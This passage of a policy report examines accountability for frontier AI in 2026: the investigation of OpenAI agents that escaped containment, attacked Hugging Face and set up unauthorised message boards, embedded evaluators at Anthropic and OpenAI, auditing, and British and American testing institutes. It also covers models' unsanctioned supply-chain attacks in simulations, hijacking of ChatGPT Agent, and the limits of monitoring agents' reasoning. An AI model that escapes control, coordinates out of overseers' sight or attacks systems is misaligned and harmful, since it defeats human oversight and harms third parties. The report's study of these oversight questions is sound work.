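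Wijk and colleagues mention in a footnote that several OpenAI researchers told them the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, but METR and Redwood had agreed not to investigate whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. The Nightingale researchers had no such agreement with OpenAI and could pursue any evidence they found. But they could not read the agents' private reasoning, which METR and Redwood had used to establish the motive for the attack on Hugging Face.

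### Questions from Congress and changes at OpenAI

On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, with questions largely about subjects that the investigation's terms had ruled out, and requested answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) asked for a list of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and acted without authorisation, and of every website they had used to coordinate. He also asked whether OpenAI had refused METR and Redwood any information, why it had limited the period they could study, and when it had told the board's safety committee about the breaches.

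It is unclear whether OpenAI answered the letter, which was a request, not a subpoena. OpenAI had already refused to tell Casar and another House Democrat, Pat Ryan, whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan promised hearings if the Democrats won the House in November, which they did. Blumenthal also used the letter to argue for his bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits.

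The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the models that pose the greatest risks to report serious incidents to the European Commission within 15 days, and the worst within two. The Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when. In the United States, no law required OpenAI to disclose either episode. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, therefore wants American transparency laws to cover incidents like these.

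OpenAI wrote that the outside assessment had informed its analysis. It announced stronger isolation for its test systems, a more centralised response to incidents, changes to training, and wider use of AI to monitor its agents' written reasoning. In September it also promised a voluntary framework for reporting incidents in which its models ignore human intentions. It is hard to tell which of these changes, if any, METR and Redwood caused. OpenAI was already under pressure from Hugging Face, the press and its own findings, and the terms prevented the two groups from judging whether the plans would work.

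The investigation gives a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to have models watch other models. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the AI analysis he had relied on was often wrong, overconfident or hard to follow, and Kahn takes this as a warning about the plan. Flagging one agent that is breaking into a website is easier than reconstructing what 1,200 agents did over several days, but both tasks depend on agents writing down their reasoning in language that people can read. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and acknowledged that its reasoning was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Blumenthal's letter cites warnings from safety researchers, including some whom OpenAI had relied on for the investigation, that the technical changes behind this could make a similar investigation harder.

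### METR's proposal and the comparison with air accidents

Before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR had described a much fuller investigation. It wanted companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which their agents defied human intentions, and to have independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR did not regard the Hugging Face attack as an isolated event because it had already documented 44 such incidents across the major developers in May 2026.

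Such an investigation would try to find what in training caused the behaviour and test whether the company's planned remedies address those causes. For example, researchers could remove part of the training data, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour disappears. The table compares what METR proposed with what it got at OpenAI.

| METR's proposal | At OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
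| Complete transcripts, or the means to recreate the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The proposal would still depend on companies' consent, which air accident investigators don't need from manufacturers. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate, takes custody of wreckage and flight recorders, and can subpoena documents and testimony. It uses the manufacturer's engineers for their knowledge, but they have no part in writing its conclusions. The board cannot punish anyone. Like the audit offices that Bovens describes, it publishes its findings and leaves others, mainly the aviation regulator, to act on them.

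A government board with legal powers would still face some of the difficulties that METR and Redwood faced. It would need help to read two billion words, and it would have to find experts who could understand an unreleased model but had not worked for the company that built it. It would probably also be slower, since air-accident investigations often take more than a year, while METR and Redwood published five weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

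The public can have both a quick investigation and a thorough one. The safety board usually issues a preliminary report within about a month and continues its work, and METR likewise suggested that a narrow first investigation could establish the basic facts. The August report established them well for one week in July. To go further, investigators would need to question the research model, search its training data and study what the agents did inside OpenAI after 13 July. Under American law, OpenAI can refuse to allow this.

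## The dispute over evaluators working inside AI companies

OpenAI gave METR and Redwood Research six days of access to study one week of its agents' behaviour. Within three weeks of their report, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders a much longer-term place in their companies.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that companies should slow the improvement of their models because of the attack on Hugging Face and because AI had begun to speed up the development of AI. He proposed that every frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its rivals.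 Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators.

### The conditions in the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, replied six days later with an open letter. More than 100 people signed it, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, Joy Buolamwini of Gender Shades and Stephen Casper, who had argued that black-box audits are insufficient. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) lists five conditions:

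1. Evaluators should be independent, keep full editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern them or do other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them report where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
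3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. Companies should limit non-disclosure agreements, let evaluators speak directly to the board and allow them to publish their evidence. Any redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests in intellectual property, customer information, privacy, security and public safety.
4. Companies should not retaliate over unflattering conclusions, for example by suing, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding if they reach such conclusions.
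5. Evaluators should have the same access as highly privileged employees, including systems, data, tools, offices and private conversations with staff. Sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties is an exception.

The exception for intellectual property is large, because intellectual property is the reason companies cite most often for keeping evidence private. The letter does not specify who decides whether a secret is "critical", and its signatories don't ask for the power to make a company act on a finding.

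### The negotiations over publication

The companies had publicly accepted much of this. Amodei said in September that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), published on 13 October, reported that both companies had privately sought significant control over publication. Its sources were two unnamed people familiar with the talks. According to Stan's summary of the report, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish* (2026), they said both companies still wanted strict control as of 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October.

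Anthropic told Reuters that this did not describe all its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports until those firms were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over entire reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could tell readers when the cuts were large.

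These replies confirm part of the story. Anthropic's right to approve reports is a veto, even if the company intends it to be temporary, and it applies to the firms with the least experience of resisting pressure. OpenAI's approach doesn't alter the conclusions, but readers who see them without the evidence have to take the evaluator's word for them.

The companies also worried that embedded evaluators would take secrets to competitors. One proposal was to have company employees watch the evaluators at work. That might stop somebody copying a file, but employees are unlikely to raise concerns in front of a colleague, so the open letter asks for private conversations. Another proposal would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would reduce leaks, but few organisations can do this work, and an evaluator who has seen only one company can't easily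 tell whether its practices are unusually bad.

### The agreements since October

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees have workspace and company equipment at Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact sensitive material. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and SecureBio, and has held early discussions with Hugging Face.

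OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that will assess its models' alignment (whether the models pursue the goals their developers intend), its safeguards and its monitoring. OpenAI has set up procedures for agreeing the scope of each project, resolving disputes and delaying publication while it deals with what an assessor has found. It had asked for that delay in September, in a list of principles that Constantin (2026) describes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay makes sense if a finding would help an attacker, but less sense if the finding is that the company broke a promise.

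METR now has a role at both companies. So if either has banned working for two AI companies at once, the ban apparently does not cover whole organisations, though it could still cover individuals.

Many safety researchers thought OpenAI's programme fell far short of Altman's pledge, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the programme did not amount to employee-level access, though he welcomed it and thought OpenAI had chosen credible partners. He noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord is much easier to fulfil than the pledge because it only commits companies to working with external auditors or evaluators.

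The difference matters when an evaluator finds something unexpected. A senior safety employee who sees a reference to an unfamiliar incident can ask about it and open the records, while an assessor working on an agreed project may have to negotiate first. METR and Redwood could not follow up what they heard in August about other unauthorised message boards.

### Trade secrets that are also evidence of risk

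The companies have good reasons to protect their secrets. Even without stealing a model, a competitor could save months by learning that an expensive line of research failed or that a cheap one worked. The company can't undo such a leak. Under American law, information also counts as a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable measures to protect it. An evaluator who later works for a rival might unintentionally reveal something, because people can't forget which methods worked. Reuters notes that both companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible share offerings, so a leak could cost investors a great deal. Each additional person with deep access is also a security risk.

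Secrecy can also serve safety. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", and people who think AI is advancing too fast have a reason to support such redactions. A company with no right to redact would probably show evaluators less, leaving them with less evidence for their conclusions.

But a company's secrets are sometimes also the evidence of risk, as METR's first assessment at Anthropic shows. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI does more of the work of building better AI, progress could outrun people's ability to check it, which was one of Amodei's own worries. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the question for eleven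 weeks. That is roughly 137 person-days, compared with at most 18 for the three people who investigated OpenAI in August.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

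Checking that last figure requires separating the effect of AI from the effects of hiring more people and buying more chips. METR examined internal data on headcount, computing power and the use of AI. Anthropic considers some information commercially sensitive, including information about computing power and training. The public needs such data to judge how far AI has taken over its own development, but a rival could use it to work out how Anthropic gets its results.

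METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. These disclosures are better than silent cuts, but readers still can't tell whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusions. METR writes that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

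Some confidential information would be of little use to a competitor. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The more accurate wording would have given competitors almost no advantage.

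In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement only because an outsider had read the private report and could publish an opinion on it. So embedded access can be useful even with heavy redaction.

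A conclusion that rests on secret evidence can be tested without publishing the evidence. A second evaluator, or a regulator with a duty of confidentiality, could examine the same unredacted material and report whether it agrees. The open letter asks companies to embed several organisations partly for this reason. Either arrangement keeps the evidence from competitors without making the public depend on a single evaluator's judgment.

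### Formal auditing

Eight months before Amodei's essay, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more formal arrangement in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Auditors with deep access to non-public information would verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its models and practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. Auditors would examine the company as a whole as well as individual models.

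The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, much as they do in the better outside evaluations today. At the fourth, they continuously verify the company's claims, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. Governments could use that level to check compliance with an international treaty. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a starting point for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The third and fourth levels need methods that don't fully exist yet.

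Assurance levels would make audits easier to compare. In August, METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI to supply the transcripts they studied. With a stated assurance level, readers would have known this without closely reading the methods. Stating the level would also discourage companies from advertising a short, friendly inspection as an audit.

To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose financial ties and observe cooling-off periods when they move between auditing and the industry. They also want standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shape the results, and alternatives to the usual arrangement in which a company pays its auditor directly.

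Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims, which evaluators working inside the company then try to verify or refute and report on publicly. Specific claims make it harder for a company to answer a damaging finding with a general assurance. But a company that writes its own claims can leave out the awkward ones, so evaluators also need to be free to investigate matters the claims don't cover. Auditors of frontier AI also do not yet have an accepted body of standards like the accounting rules that financial auditors use.

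### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic also pays Accenture for its evaluation work, although Anthropic said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture has another reason to keep Anthropic happy, because in December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership under which about 30,000 Accenture staff would learn to use Anthropic's Claude. Accenture therefore does not look independent by the standard of the open letter, which was published at almost the same time as the evaluation deal and says that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies.

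Financial auditing shows why evaluators' independence matters. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned more in 2000 from other services to the energy company Enron than from auditing it, and approved accounts that later proved badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients and created a board to inspect auditors.

METR avoids the most direct conflict of interest by taking no payment from the companies, but Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, makes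 a similar complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum as a whole, whose members often share donors and former colleagues with the industry.

The forum has its own independence standard, AEF-1, but Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) finds gaps in it. The employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they examine, but the standard does not expressly prohibit a competitor from controlling them. Ownership is a practical concern because Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, took part in a 2025 funding round for Goodfire, one of OpenAI's new assessors. Bak-Coleman also imagines an evaluator who, during the evaluation, is offered a job by the company at four times their salary and worries that a harsh report would keep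 them from being invited back.

These ties create incentives to soften findings, but they don't prove that anyone has done so. METR contradicted Anthropic in print over the early warning threshold a few weeks after Anthropic had given it an office. Banning everyone with past ties would exclude many of the people who know how frontier models work, because most of them learned it at one of these companies or from friends who work there. Longer cooling-off periods and a ban on job talks during an evaluation would exclude fewer of them.

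Pooled funding would keep an evaluator from losing its income if it offended one company. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that companies contribute to a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help set up. But evaluators would still depend on the companies' approval if the companies decided who received the money, or if each could refuse to admit an evaluator it disliked.

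Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In banking, paying for supervision doesn't let a bank choose who does it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, gets most of its money from compulsory fees on those banks. It sends its own examiners, and a bank that dislikes them can't withhold the fee or choose someone else. Industry money threatens an evaluator's independence less when the industry has no say over how the evaluator spends it.

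### Who has to act on a finding

Bank examiners publish very little, because the law treats most of their findings as confidential. But their agency can order a bank to change its conduct and fine it if it refuses. By contrast, evaluators embedded at AI companies can publish conclusions but can't order anything, and Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. Apollo Research, which is about to do this work at OpenAI, warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in companies' decisions.

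None of the voluntary schemes would require a company to act on a damaging report. The open letter would protect evaluators' right to publish their findings and take them to the board, so board members could no longer claim ignorance. Formal audits would make the findings easier to compare and harder to dismiss. Pooled funding would make evaluators less afraid to report them. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating an industry standards body. Such a body might eventually penalise a member, but its members would write the rules.

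Amodei now wants legislation, and the principles he proposed in November include compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators with employee-like access (Mowshowitz, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). California and dozens of countries also want mandatory audits, according to News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). In Congress, the House's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, July 2026) and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act both contain audit provisions. Any bill that has not passed both chambers by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, will lapse.

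A law requiring audits would remove a company's power to refuse one. The company might still be able to choose a lenient auditor, however, and it could comply with the law without acting on a critical report. To close those gaps, the law would also have to let a public body approve or assign the auditors, give that body the unredacted findings, and require it to decide within a fixed time whether the company must change anything.

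## Government testing institutes in Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States already have public bodies that examine frontier models, often before release. The British government set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, originally as the AI Safety Institute. The American body, a small unit of the Commerce Department, was also first called the AI Safety Institute. It then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both bodies have government authority, but neither has a legal right to access the models.

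### Access by consent

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that Britain's testing institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. The British government's 2025 memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI are not legally binding.

American access also depends on the companies' consent. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to give the centre major new models before and after release. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes as voluntary both the companies' cooperation under President Biden and the safety pact that President Trump asked them to join in September 2026. Moon (2026), in *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models*, wrote in June that officials were asking Meta for models to review,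 which they would not have needed to do if they could have required Meta to provide them.

Governments have relied more on legal authority to get information. Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, until Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October 2026 that developers must report security incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Reports like these give officials background information, but officials still can't test the models for themselves.

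The European Union has gone further. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses.

The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. That agency buys the cars it rates from dealers, so manufacturers can't refuse to have them tested. A testing institute can similarly open an ordinary account to examine any model on public sale, or download an open-weight one. But it can only start after release, and with a commercial model it faces the same safeguards as any other customer. Government testers need the company's consent to start earlier or to test a version without those safeguards.

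### Money, staff and publication

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. It can use those machines to run open-weight models or analyse large numbers of transcripts, but they are less useful with a closed model that the developer keeps on its own servers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than private companies. They count ten other countries that have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

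The American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, and has lost staff. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute is now also its acting director. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The company may sincerely want competent testers, but a company could also prefer voluntary federal testing to compulsory rules.

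The institutes now differ most in what they publish. The American centre used to release evaluations, including a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it has stopped. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why.

The British institute still publishes results, including some that are unwelcome to the companies that supply its models. On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. A company that disliked such a report could withhold its next model, but OpenAI gave the institute a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra six weeks later. A critical report therefore need not end the relationship, though one case doesn't show that the institute never softens a finding to protect its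 access.

The institute also published an account of unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its routine cyber tests. On 1 October it described the security changes it had made to its tests and the work that remained. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, and a government that tests models with their safeguards off takes on a similar risk.

### The test on a simulated company network

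On 1 December 2026 the British institute published results from its hardest cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can try to attack without harming anyone. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder successor with stronger security controls.

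Unlike the institute's earlier ranges, Zero Energy contains no deliberate weakness for the model to find. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The aim was to learn whether a model could find and use a way in by itself, according to the institute's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Constantin reports the results for three OpenAI models in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

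| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, who heads the institute, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

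Twelve successes in twelve runs don't prove that GPT-6.2 Astra would always succeed. If its true success rate were *p*, the chance of twelve successes in a row would be *p*¹², and

*p*¹² = 0.05 when *p* ≈ 0.78

so the runs are hard to reconcile with a true rate below about 78%. That figure applies to this one network and these test conditions. The count for GPT-6 Astra also leaves out any run that did not finish.

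Three conditions favoured the models: the institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly warns that the result does not mean a member of the public could use the ordinary version to break into a real company's network. The test didn't measure how well the safeguards would stop such a person. OpenAI reports that, in its own tests of attempts to get round the cyber safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

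If the median costs are typical, model use for the 23 successful runs cost about $7,000 in total. Building a realistic network and finding people who could judge the results cost far more, so a testing body with cheap access to models but few staff could not have done this work.

OpenAI judged that both Astra models met its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and the institute said its results supported that judgment. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model could meet this threshold by planning and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. Zero Energy comes fairly close to that description, though a real target would usually have people watching for intruders.

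Outside confirmation is useful because the rating otherwise depends on OpenAI's word. If OpenAI had chosen a milder rating, the institute's disagreement would have been more useful, since companies have more reason to understate a danger than to exaggerate it. Even then, the institute could not have changed the rating or delayed the release.

Timing also limited the institute's influence. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, OpenAI launched the model less than a week later, and the public saw the results on 1 December. Charnock and colleagues had asked for at least 20 working days of testing, even at their lowest level of access. Officials did act on the results, but they addressed the possible victims, with the National Cyber Security Centre telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

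### Weaknesses that companies fixed

Government testers have also found faults that a company then repaired. In September 2025 OpenAI described what the American centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites and software for its user. The centre had early access to the product and later tested the released version. It found two security flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit. The testers then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. A real attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day after the centre reported them.

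In the same account, OpenAI wrote that the British institute had sent it more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse. Some of the reports led to engineering changes. OpenAI had given the institute three things that an ordinary customer would not have had: unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, a version of the model that does not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the monitor that looks for dangerous conversations.

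The ChatGPT Agent case is the clearest evidence that government testing makes a product safer, because testers found and demonstrated the flaws and OpenAI repaired them, all within a short time. Government power had less to do with this result, since OpenAI made the repairs because it wanted a secure product, much as it would have done for a private security researcher. A company has less reason to cooperate when the remedy is to delay a profitable model.

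The public also knows about this case because OpenAI chose to describe it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, citing the annual report of the institute's government department. Readers can't learn from that total which companies had the faults or whether they fixed them all. OpenAI says that internal and external testers attacked GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and that it fixed problems they found, but it doesn't make clear what part, if any, governments played.

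### The American request to test first

In September 2026 the British institute temporarily lost some of its access. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relays a Politico report that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg.

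A senior American official said the government wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. That is a serious reason when a model can find unknown weaknesses in software, because officials need time to repair theirs. The official also said "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The companies' nationality is a reason to want priority, but it has little to do with safety. The British institute had typically tested models before their release, so if the policy was old, it had not previously prevented this.

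Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute. The company announced that only certain American organisations could use the model and that it was working with the government to widen access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) links the request to three more models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed this to Kelly.

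The loss was greater with Mythos 5.1. British testers could at least have used the other three models as customers once the companies launched them on 22 September, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to selected Americans. A British law requiring a test before a model went on sale in Britain would not have helped, because Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 there.

On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed the restriction. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) repeats the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied privately and that the institute would again see unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The White House and the companies did not immediately comment when Reuters asked. The November test of GPT-6.2 Astra supports the report, at least for OpenAI,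 because the institute had a version before launch. It remains unclear whether American agencies still test models first.

Butcher calls the original instruction an order, while most accounts describe a request. In practice the difference may have been small. Earlier in the year, the American government had blocked Anthropic from giving its latest models to foreign nationals, so the company had good reason to take a request seriously. The British institute's access therefore depends on the American government allowing it, as well as on the companies' consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the institute should prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies. It already has some such value, since safety non-profits around the world use its evaluation tools, which no foreign government can easily take away.

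### The American centre and the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), summarising a report in The Information, says the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House from CAISI, the agency that might have tested those models first. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, whose office had asked the companies to keep new models from the British. Six months earlier, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage CAISI.

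In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that centre staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there. A White House official had explained the October plan to The Information by saying that coordination problems with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions. Supporters think the change could also bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money than its current $10 million a year.

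Critics fear that officials will weaken or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in charge. The critics have not identified an altered finding, but outsiders could not detect one because the centre no longer publishes. The October plan cannot have caused this silence, because Congress was already asking about it in August. But Kratsios and Cairncross had been invited to help run the centre months before that.

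The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to Trump's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from a council of scientific advisers.

The British institute is also close to its government. The AI Security Institute's page on the government website lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, although the institute's own site still lists it under the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. A minister in either country who wanted to soften a finding would have opportunities to do so. Regular publication makes this harder, because people would notice if reports suddenly stopped or left out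 a model.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, says the institute is treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. Companies can continue to ignore its advice while it is only a partner, but if it became an enforcer, they might share less with it unless the law also gave it a right to access their models.

### The unpublished framework

The American public cannot read the rules its government uses to examine AI models. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right wrote to the White House asking it to publish its voluntary AI security framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). Reuters reports that CAISI has a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment, which is probably the same document.

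Publication matters more because the framework is voluntary. People can read a law and complain to a court or a legislator when a company breaks it. If a voluntary arrangement is secret, they can't tell whether a company broke a promise or never made one. The September safety pact has the same problem, since the administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

The White House could have good reasons to withhold some of the framework. A developer that knows the exact test questions can train a model to pass them, and a list of the dangers the government can't yet detect would help an attacker. Neither reason applies to the basic terms, such as which companies take part, how long before release they hand over a model, and what happens if testers find something alarming.

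### When only the government knows

Suppose CAISI finds a serious danger in a new model and tells the White House, which persuades the company to delay the release. By Bovens's definition, the government has held the company to account, even if nobody else hears about it.

The White House might instead ignore the same finding because it wants the company to stay ahead of China. The two cases would look almost the same to the public, which wouldn't know about the finding in either. Voters therefore couldn't reward the government for the first decision or punish it for the second. A state can use private knowledge to hold a company accountable to the state, but this becomes public accountability only if someone can check what the state did with that knowledge.

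Legislators on intelligence committees hear secret evidence about spy agencies and can object on the public's behalf. A committee could examine CAISI's findings in the same way, even if they were not published, but its members would have to know that the findings exist and be able to insist on seeing them. So far the public has learned about the centre's troubles largely from anonymous former officials.

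Britain's AI Security Institute can publish unfavourable results and take its concerns to the top of government. On 30 November the prime minister's office published a letter that the institute had sent to Andy Burnham the day before. But the institute can't fine the companies it tests, most of which are American, or stop them from releasing a model. The American government has more power over those companies but currently tells the public less about how it uses that power.

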